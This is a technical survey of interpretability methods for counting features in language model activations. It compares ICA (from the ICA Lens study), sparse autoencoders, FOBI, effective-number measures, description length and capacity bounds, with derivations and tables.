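A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran FastICA on 300-dimensional embeddings and found components with recognisable themes. For example, "ferrari" scores highly on one component for cars and another for Italian things. They also ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages and found closely matching components. When they used the components to translate English words into five other languages, the top candidate was right 19% of the time, compared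 with 1% for principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses directions by variance alone. The matches across languages are good evidence that the components reflect real structure, because a chance pattern in one language's data would not recur in another's.

ICA did less well against sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAE features with ICA components, PCA components and random directions in the small language model Pythia-70M. One language model described each direction from example texts, and another used the description to predict the direction's activations on other texts. SAE features scored best overall. ICA came second and roughly matched the SAE in layer 4.

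The comparison was uneven because the SAEs had 10 to 50 times as much data as ICA. Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on only about 4 million activation vectors because it converged slowly. One of the researchers explained in a comment under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a forum post about the work, that they hadn't found a working GPU version.

Cunningham and colleagues attributed ICA's lead over the other alternatives to its search for non-Gaussian directions, but the correlation between a direction's kurtosis and its interpretability score was weak (0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table).

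### How ICA Lens fits its components

Liu and Han argue in *ICA Lens* that ICA's poor reputation was partly due to its software. They wrote a GPU version of parallel FastICA and ran it on every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, with a million activation vectors per layer. Their search maximises a measure based on the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, rather than kurtosis. This function grows much more slowly than the fourth power used in kurtosis, so extreme values affect the measure less.

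The usual convergence rule requires every component to settle, so one oscillating component can cause a whole layer to fail. Liu and Han normalised the activation vectors and also accepted layers that failed this rule if at least 95% of their components had settled. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers converged.

| Input to FastICA | Strict rule | With the relaxed rule as a fallback |
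|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2 | 6 |
| Normalised activations | 8 | 10 |

Normalising therefore made the larger difference. Liu and Han kept the unsettled components in the accepted layers but marked them as unstable.

### Why the component numbers are not feature counts

Liu and Han first fit each layer with p components, the most that FastICA can return. If the fit fails both rules, they halve the number of components and try again, until the fit converges or the number reaches a minimum of 16. For GPT-2 Small, the possible results are therefore 768, 384, 192 and so on. This procedure could not return 400 for a layer with 400 features, or more than 768 for a layer with 100,000.

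A later release for Gemma shows how much the number of components depends on the fitting procedure. In the original study, none of the 47 components that Liu and Han sampled from Gemma's layers had an index above 890. This would be practically impossible if every layer had 2,304 components, Gemma's full dimension, so most layers must have had 1,152 or fewer. In the later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, all 26 layers have 2,304. Both versions used the same model and a million tokens from the same text collection, but the number of components at least doubled in most layers. The later fits all ran for exactly 50 iterations, which suggests that they stopped at a preset limit rather than at convergence.

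The additional components may also be less reliable. A direction that points at one sample has a false excess kurtosis of about p²/N, where p is the number of dimensions and N is the number of samples. With a million samples, this is 1.3 in 1,152 dimensions and 5.3 in 2,304.

### Can people interpret the components?

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, including its token embeddings, and an expert annotator labelled them. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary and its two ends can have different meanings, so the annotator labelled the end with the strongest activation. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026), which applies ICA to image tokens in vision-language models, examines both ends.

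The annotator looked at the highest-scoring texts, proposed a label, and then wrote some prompts that should activate the component and some that shouldn't. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", scored −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 when "through" replaced it. A component for gaming language responded strongly to advice about fighting a dragon, but hardly at all to a similar sentence about dinner.

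Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, and 127 of these labels were high-confidence. Most labels described single words or short phrases, such as "Very" or "Family name". Others were broader, such as "Study protocol" and "Refer back to one of two recently introduced alternatives". A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and judged 121 to be supported and the other 6 partly supported.

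These results show that people can describe most components, but not that the components match the features the model uses. Both experts worked for the study, and the second knew each label before testing it. The study also didn't mix in random directions as a control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that such a control matters in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where they trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting directions. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge which of 100 texts activated it, so guessing would score about 0.5. The near-random features averaged 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones.

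In a stricter version, a fixed random projection determined when each feature could activate, and training could adjust only the threshold and the output direction. About 30% of these features still scored above 0.7. This is well below the success rate in the ICA audit, but the two scales aren't comparable. A better test would give annotators ICA components mixed with random directions, without telling them which were which.

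The audit provides weak evidence that non-Gaussian directions are easier to interpret. Seven of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 0.5 or less, and all seven received a low-confidence label or no label. However, the annotator could see each component's kurtosis in the annotation software.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

ICA and SAEs have different objectives, so directions that both find are more likely to be real features. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer, using cosine similarity. Among the audited GPT-2 components, the lowest cosine was 0.10, the median 0.44 and the highest 0.75. The closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the median is well above chance but far from a match. The SAE feature usually activated on the same token as the ICA component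 when the cosine was moderate or high, but was inactive when the cosine was very low.

Liu and Han also used SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. One test trains a classifier on the few features that best separate texts on a given subject, such as world news, from other texts. On this test, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and outperformed PCA and a dictionary method that needs less compute. On one layer of Gemma, it also outperformed SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

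Another test sets the features most associated with a subject to zero, then checks whether this affects the classifier for that subject more than the classifiers for other subjects. ICA did better than the public SAEs when few features were removed, but the SAEs caught up as the number grew. For GPT-2 Small, the test counts the two ends of each ICA component as separate features, for a total of 1,536. Removing 500 of them, about a third, inevitably affects other subjects. Liu and Han caution that this test can be sensitive to its settings.

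These benchmarks provide little information about the number of features. They test broad categories such as news topics, sentiment and programming languages, which a few hundred directions could easily cover. A dictionary could do well on every benchmark and still lack most of a model's rare features.

### How non-Gaussian are the directions?

In all three models, ICA directions had higher kurtosis than SAE directions. Part of this gap arises because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and because Liu and Han measured the two methods differently. They measured ICA components along the directions that read them out, but measured SAE features along the directions that write them into the activation, which also pick up other features.

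The excess kurtoses of individual components are more useful for estimating superposition. The full random sample of 50 GPT-2 components is more representative than the four examples with values from 23 to 298. Excess kurtosis in the full sample ranges from −1.1 to 298, with a median of about 23, and only one component is below 3.

These values are far higher than the roughly 0.5 that the equal-feature model predicts for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 features and 50 active at once. Chance can't explain the difference, since a direction that points at a single sample has a false kurtosis of only about 0.6 with a million tokens. It would be about 0.1 with the 5.5 million tokens used in a later release, *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*.

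There may be much less superposition. Since the equal-feature prediction is roughly p²/(Lm), a value of 23 requires Lm to be about 26,000. For example, the layer could have roughly 1,000 features with 25 active at once.

Features may also vary in strength from one activation to the next. If their values when active follow an exponential distribution, the prediction rises sixfold, to about 3. This variation alone can't account for a median of 23.

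A third explanation is that some features are much stronger than others and FastICA finds mainly the strong ones. A feature that is on for one token in 492, as in the equal-feature model, has an excess kurtosis of 487. It has to account for about 22% of the variance along its own direction to produce an excess kurtosis of 23 there, because 487 × 0.22² ≈ 23. In the equal-feature model, it accounts for only 3%.

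The activations could contain many such features. The shares of all features add up to p, so 768 features with 22% each would take up the equivalent of 167 dimensions, leaving 601 for the other 23,808 features. If the feature directions are random, the strong features would need to be only about three times as strong as the others when active. The true ratio would have to be a little higher, because ICA's directions must be perpendicular in whitened space, which would blur the strong features somewhat.

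Co-occurring features could have a similar effect. If several features usually turn on together, the activation moves along the sum of their directions, and ICA may find one strong component instead of several weak ones. Labels such as "Bank, Mortgage" and "Arrest, Conviction" fit this explanation, but they could equally describe single features.

### Estimating a component's share of the variance

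The published scores make it possible to check whether the components are unusually strong. Whitening gives every component a variance of 1. Suppose a component takes the value v on a small fraction a of tokens and is roughly Gaussian on the rest. The active tokens then contribute about av² to the variance and av⁴ to the excess kurtosis, which gives

$$\text{share of variance} \approx \frac{\text{excess kurtosis}}{v^2}.$$

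Liu and Han list scores for two activating prompts for each of their four GPT-2 examples:

| Label | Excess kurtosis | Size of the two scores | Estimated share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | 298 | 22.4 and 22.7 | 58–59% |
| Scientific research, citation | 33 | 9.5 and 16.0 | 13–37% |
| Gaming language | 31 | 21.5 and 16.4 | 7–11% |
| Repetition of a section header | 23 | 11.2 and 7.5 | 18–41% |

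All four shares are above the 3% that 24,576 equal features would have. The same formulas imply that the "After" component is on for about one token in 870, which is plausible for such a common word. The estimates are rough because they rely on two prompts per component, and Liu and Han chose both the components and the prompts as clear examples. If typical activations are weaker than these, the true shares are higher.

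This supports the idea that FastICA finds strong features, or strong groups of features, but it doesn't show how many weak features there are. As long as the weak features' combined share of the variance stayed the same, there could be thousands or millions of them without much effect on the strong components.

### Kurtosis and context

Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needs. For tokens on which a component was strongly active, they gave the model only the last few tokens up to that point and found the shortest run, up to 11 tokens, that kept the component among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

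In Gemma, for instance, a component for the word "data" needs only that token and has an excess kurtosis of 234, while one labelled "Accusation of bad behavior" needs 4.6 tokens on average and has an excess kurtosis of 4.3. Fourth-order methods therefore probably detect features for particular words most easily. Detecting features that depend on wider context, which may include many of those that matter for safety, would take more data.

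### What FOBI would probably find

FastICA's results suggest that FOBI's tests would have plenty of signal. In the GPT-2 sample, 49 of 50 components have an excess kurtosis of at least 3. A million independent tokens should be enough to detect kurtosis that large if the components are independent of one another. In layers where all 768 components converged, the tests would probably return a number close to 768. As in the superposition model, that number would be only a lower bound on the number of features.

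FOBI would have much more trouble recovering the components themselves. About half of the sampled GPT-2 components have an excess kurtosis between 11 and 61. If one layer had the same distribution, around 384 components would fall in this range, with an average gap of 0.13 between neighbours. The formula from Miettinen and colleagues implies that FOBI would need roughly 200 million independent tokens to keep the typical leakage between two neighbours at 0.1. With a million tokens, its eigenvectors would be arbitrary blends of components with similar kurtosis. Liu and Han's labels therefore aren't evidence that FOBI's directions would be interpretable.

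FOBI would still need fewer computing resources. *Future projects*, a page by the ICA Lens team, says that larger models will need a version of the team's method that doesn't hold the whole data set in memory as one matrix. FOBI can process activations in batches because it only has to accumulate two p × p matrices.

A researcher could also use the released components to test the independence assumption directly, by computing the FOBI matrix in the coordinates of the ICA components, with activations normalised as they were for ICA. If the components are independent, every off-diagonal entry should be close to zero, and each diagonal entry should equal p + 2 plus that component's excess kurtosis. Large departures from these values would mean that the components' sizes depend on one another, and their individual kurtoses then wouldn't predict FOBI's eigenvalues.

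## How do other ways of estimating the number of features compare?

FOBI can count at most p features, so estimating the true number, m, requires another method. Most alternatives start from a trained dictionary, and each counts something slightly different. The calculations in this section are new unless a source is named.

### Counting the latents of a sparse autoencoder

The simplest estimate of m is the number of an SAE's latents (its learned directions) that ever activate. This gives about 11.7 million for the largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, but Shi and colleagues report that the researchers who trained it expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features.

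One might hope to find m by widening the dictionary until the error stops falling. Shi and colleagues quote a curve that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With W latents, the share of variance left unexplained is about

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

Each doubling of W shrinks the second term by about a fifth. The term would fall to 0.01 at about 47 million latents, but nothing in the curve marks that or any other width as the number of features. The constant 0.186 is also an extrapolation beyond the widths that Engels and colleagues measured.

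An SAE with the right width can still fail to recover the features. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They trained four types of SAE on this data, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per sample. When all the features were equally common, one type (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one of those three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

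In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance was about 71% for all four, so it did not reflect this difference.

SAEs can also overcount. In an example by Makelov and colleagues (2025) that Shi and colleagues describe, the data come from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, which the example treats as two features. A random dictionary with 1,000 latents scores better on the SAE training objective than the best dictionary with two. (If the clouds are equally wide, FOBI would return 1, the single dimension that separates their centres.)

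Something similar happens in language models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes ten latents that track one quantity, the number of characters so far in a line of text. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and so on. These latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, and some split further.

Merging causes the opposite error. According to Shi and colleagues, a dictionary that is too narrow tends to combine correlated features into one latent. Missed and merged features lower the live-latent count while split features raise it, so the count is neither an upper nor a lower bound on m.

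### Are latents the right units to count?

Leask and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Shi and colleagues summarise, tested whether latents are basic units by training a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the directions of a first one, which had 49,152 latents and was trained on GPT-2. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance of the first one's directions, using about four latents for each direction. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 6% of a random direction in 768 dimensions. Many latents therefore seem to be combinations of more general parts, although the experiment decomposed the first SAE's weights and didn't test whether the model uses those parts.

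Leask and colleagues also added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding all the latents that had no close match in the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by about 10%, so some of them carried new information. When they trained two dictionaries of the same width from different random starts, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine of at least 0.7. The latents therefore depend more on the dictionary's width than on its random start.

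High benchmark scores don't show that a dictionary has found the right units. Korznikov and colleagues' near-random dictionaries, which have frozen or constrained random parts, almost matched fully trained ones on interpretability. They scored 0.69 on predicting a concept from individual latents, against 0.72 for trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about an entity without changing others. Shi and colleagues point out that such dictionaries don't do this well on every test. When Makelov and colleagues used latents to control a known circuit in GPT-2, a frozen random dictionary did much worse than trained ones.

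### Effective numbers

An effective number gives less weight to minor components instead of counting every one equally. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, apply this idea to SAE latents. They compute each latent's share $q_i$ of the total activation across many samples, and define the number of effective features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big),$$

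the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, F is 2.6. F can exceed p, but not the number of latents in the dictionary.

Rare features contribute little to F. Suppose a perfect SAE had one latent per feature, and the share of the i-th most active feature were proportional to 1/i. F would be about 2,900 with 100,000 features and about 10,900 with a million. Recovering m from F would therefore require knowing the shape of the distribution, including the rare features that SAEs mostly miss.

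For one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that 21,000 latents were active but only 5,600 were effective. (A figure caption gives 10,000 for the same layer.) They tested their measure, F, on 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 features through five neurons, and it had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the networks' weights. That supports using F to rank networks, but a measure that always gave half the right value would have the same correlation.

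The result also depends on the SAE's sparsity penalty. In a network trained on a simple logical task, F levelled off with increasing dictionary size when the penalty was at least 0.1, but kept growing when it was 0.01. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings instead of reading F as an absolute count.

Their best evidence that the estimate can be read as an absolute count comes from small networks that reverse a sequence. These networks settled at about 12 effective features, and performance fell when the researchers compressed them to fewer dimensions than that. But these networks don't superpose features, so the agreement is little evidence about cases where m is larger than p.

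Other effective numbers need no dictionary. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals p when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when all the variance is in one direction. When features in superposition are spread evenly, it equals p for any m, so it saturates just as FOBI does.

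A few high-variance directions can also make the participation ratio very small. If one of 768 directions has as much variance as the other 767 combined, and those 767 have equal variance, the ratio drops from 768 to about 4. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, while it takes hundreds in models whose activations grow gradually. Whitening removes these differences in variance before FOBI looks for non-Gaussian directions, so the two methods use complementary information.

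Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small neighbourhood of the data. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface, so one can estimate the intrinsic dimension from this growth. A closed curve that winds through six dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, whereas FOBI counts 6.

With sparse features, the intrinsic dimension should be closer to L than to m. If 50 features of varying strength are active on a token, small changes in their strengths move the activation vector in up to 50 directions. The thousands of inactive features don't add to this local dimension, so it is unsuitable for finding m. It would also be difficult to estimate, because few neighbouring samples would have exactly the same active features.

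### Choosing the width by description length

Minimizing description length is a principled way to choose a dictionary's width. The activations can be encoded as a file that contains the dictionary, each token's active latents and their values, and the remaining errors. The best width is the one that makes this file shortest. Bereska and colleagues credit Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) with applying this idea to SAEs.

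The bits needed to specify which latents are active limit the width. Specifying 50 active latents takes about 515 bits per token with 24,576 latents and 782 bits with a million. Each doubling of the width adds about 50 bits per token, so it shortens the total description only if smaller errors or fewer active latents save more than that. This discourages some pointless splitting, which would increase a count of live latents.

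But the answer depends on how much data there is. At 16 bits per number, storing one direction in 768 dimensions takes 12,288 bits. A feature that is active on one token in a million appears about 1,000 times in a billion tokens, so a latent for it is worth including if it saves more than 12 bits per appearance, beyond the bits needed to identify it. In ten million tokens, the feature appears only ten times, so the latent would have to save more than 1,200 bits each time. The same model would therefore seem to have more features in a larger sample. The answer also depends on how precise the reconstruction must be, because at finer precision even small errors take many bits to correct.

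Description length may be more useful for choosing what kind of unit to count than for finding the exact number of units. Shi and colleagues mention work by Fel and colleagues (2026) on image models, in which small multidimensional blocks scored better on this criterion than single directions. Counting blocks would avoid treating every segment of a curve as a separate feature.

### How many features could fit

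Capacity bounds don't use activations. Garg and colleagues' bound for linear probes is a width p of order k² log m for m features, with at most k active at once, so m can grow exponentially with p/k². They also prove that adding a threshold or a similar nonlinearity to each probe barely helps if the probes have to work for every combination of k features.

Identifying the active features is easier for typical combinations than for every possible combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a readout that subtracts a small constant and then applies a ReLU. If the feature directions are suitably spread, this readout identifies all the active on/off features with high probability when their average number is up to order p/log m. A guarantee for every combination allows only about √p active features. For p = 4,096 and a million features, these limits are roughly 300 and 64, ignoring constants.

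Limited numerical precision gives an upper bound on m, but a very loose one. If each of 768 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, a vector carries at most 6,144 bits. That is enough to specify which 50 features are active out of about 10³⁸, far more than a network plausibly has. Like the other bounds, this one limits how many features a layer could hold without estimating how many it actually holds.

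The overlap between directions might seem more informative, since more features in the same space must interfere more. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examine the smallest possible average squared interference under a linear readout,

$$\frac{m-p}{p\,(m-1)}.$$

At p = 768, the minimum is 0.00126 for 24,576 features and 0.00130 for a million, so it hardly depends on m. Random directions also come within 0.05% of the minimum, so being close to it is not evidence of learned structure.

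Borobia and colleagues tested 40 released weight matrices, most of them SAE dictionaries, and found that all were further from the minimum than random directions, by between 0.6% and 20%. They trace the excess to directions having unequal shares of the available dimensions. In the formulas for superposition, these shares are the squared lengths $\|w_j\|^2$ if all features have equal variance. Real dictionaries therefore don't fit the equal-feature model, but the unequal shares don't determine m either.

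### Replacing one question with several

Shi and colleagues conclude that "how many features does a model have?" needs to be split into separate questions. They keep three of the counts from the colour-plane table (features represented, features readable together and dictionary width) and add the number of features that a network can compute. They also argue that any test for more features than dimensions must specify a list of features, an error tolerance and a class of decoders.

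The packing degree is the largest number of overlapping features on a given list that one decoder can read within a set tolerance, divided by the number of dimensions, p. For example, two independent on/off features might point in opposite directions along one dimension, each active on 1% of samples. A ReLU decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance, while a linear one explains only half. With a tolerance of 10%, the packing degree is therefore 2 for the ReLU decoder and 0 for the linear one.

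This example strongly supports requiring a list, because the activations alone can't show that the single dimension contains two features, but someone who already knows the features can check both. The case for requiring a list is weaker when the features are independent and non-Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line, because the distribution of the activations then determines m. Whether to accept a count without a list therefore depends largely on whether the features can be assumed independent, which is doubtful for language models.

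A packing degree above 1 would demonstrate superposition for the listed features, but a low value could just mean that the list was short or the decoder poor. Shi and colleagues found no reported measurement of the packing degree in a trained network.

### Comparison with FOBI

Korznikov and colleagues' planted features are a useful test for comparing these methods. The test has 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at once. FOBI would need only about 11,000 samples to return 100 features. The rank of the fourth-cumulant matrix K could reach the correct count of 3,200, because its maximum is 5,050, but it would need one to two billion samples by the same approximations as for GPT-2 Small. The experiment is feasible because the matrix is small.

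The rank method would fail when features have unequal frequencies, much as SAEs do. If all features are equally strong when active, each contributes to K in proportion to its frequency. The rarest planted features would contribute about 1/2,000 as much as in the equal-frequency test, and detecting them would take millions of times more data.

| Method | What it estimates | Ceiling | Main assumptions | Cost | Result with planted features |
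|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOBI tests | Non-Gaussian dimensions | p | Gaussian noise, independent samples | One pass through the data | Correct in small simulations with enough samples; 100 expected for the 3,200 features |
| Rank of K | m | p(p+1)/2 | Independent features, generic directions | 349 GB at p = 768 | 3,200 expected with equal frequencies and over a billion samples |
| Live SAE latents | Directions useful for sparse reconstruction | Chosen width | Sparse features with one direction each | About 12 GPU-hours per dictionary for Gemma 2 2B | 7–43% of features recovered with unequal frequencies |
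| Entropy of latents | Latents weighted by activity | Chosen width | A good SAE, comparable settings | An SAE plus about 20,000 samples | Correlation of 0.94 with reference values |
| Participation ratio | Dimensions with most of the variance | p | Variance reflects importance | One pass | About 100 expected for the 3,200 features |
| Intrinsic dimension | Local degrees of freedom | p | Dense sampling | Distances between samples | Near 20 expected with ideal sampling |
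| Description length | Width with the shortest code | Largest width tried | A coding scheme and a precision | Several dictionaries | Expected to grow with the sample |
| Capacity bounds | Features that could fit | Depends on the decoder | Fixed sparsity and error | No data needed | Not applicable |
| Packing degree | Readable listed features per dimension | List length divided by p | A list, a tolerance and a decoder | Labelled data and a decoder | 2 for two rare opposite features in one dimension |

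### Using FOBI alongside a dictionary

FOBI could be most useful as a quick check before training an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their Gemma 2 2B dictionaries on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one A100. Once the same model had computed a million activation vectors, fitting FOBI to them would take seconds on similar hardware.

If the tests found only 1,500 non-Gaussian dimensions out of Gemma's 2,304, a researcher could train the SAE on those dimensions and reduce its computation by about a third. Little would be lost, because SAEs gain almost nothing from Gaussian data. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Gao and colleagues (2025) whose scaling exponents imply that doubling the SAE's width reduces reconstruction error by about 3% on Gaussian data and 16% on GPT-2 activations. But the ICA results for GPT-2 suggest that many layers are non-Gaussian in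 nearly every dimension, and the reduction in computation would be small for those layers.

FOBI could also be run on an SAE's reconstruction errors, since features the SAE missed would make those errors non-Gaussian. Repeating the test with wider SAEs would show whether the non-Gaussian part of the error shrinks.

Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues could predict 70–95% of the variation in the squared length of an SAE's error from the activation vector. The errors are thus consistently larger on some tokens than on others, and this shared scale would raise every eigenvalue even if no features were missing. A researcher would first have to divide each error by its predicted length, then use a Gaussian-noise baseline, as with normalised activations.
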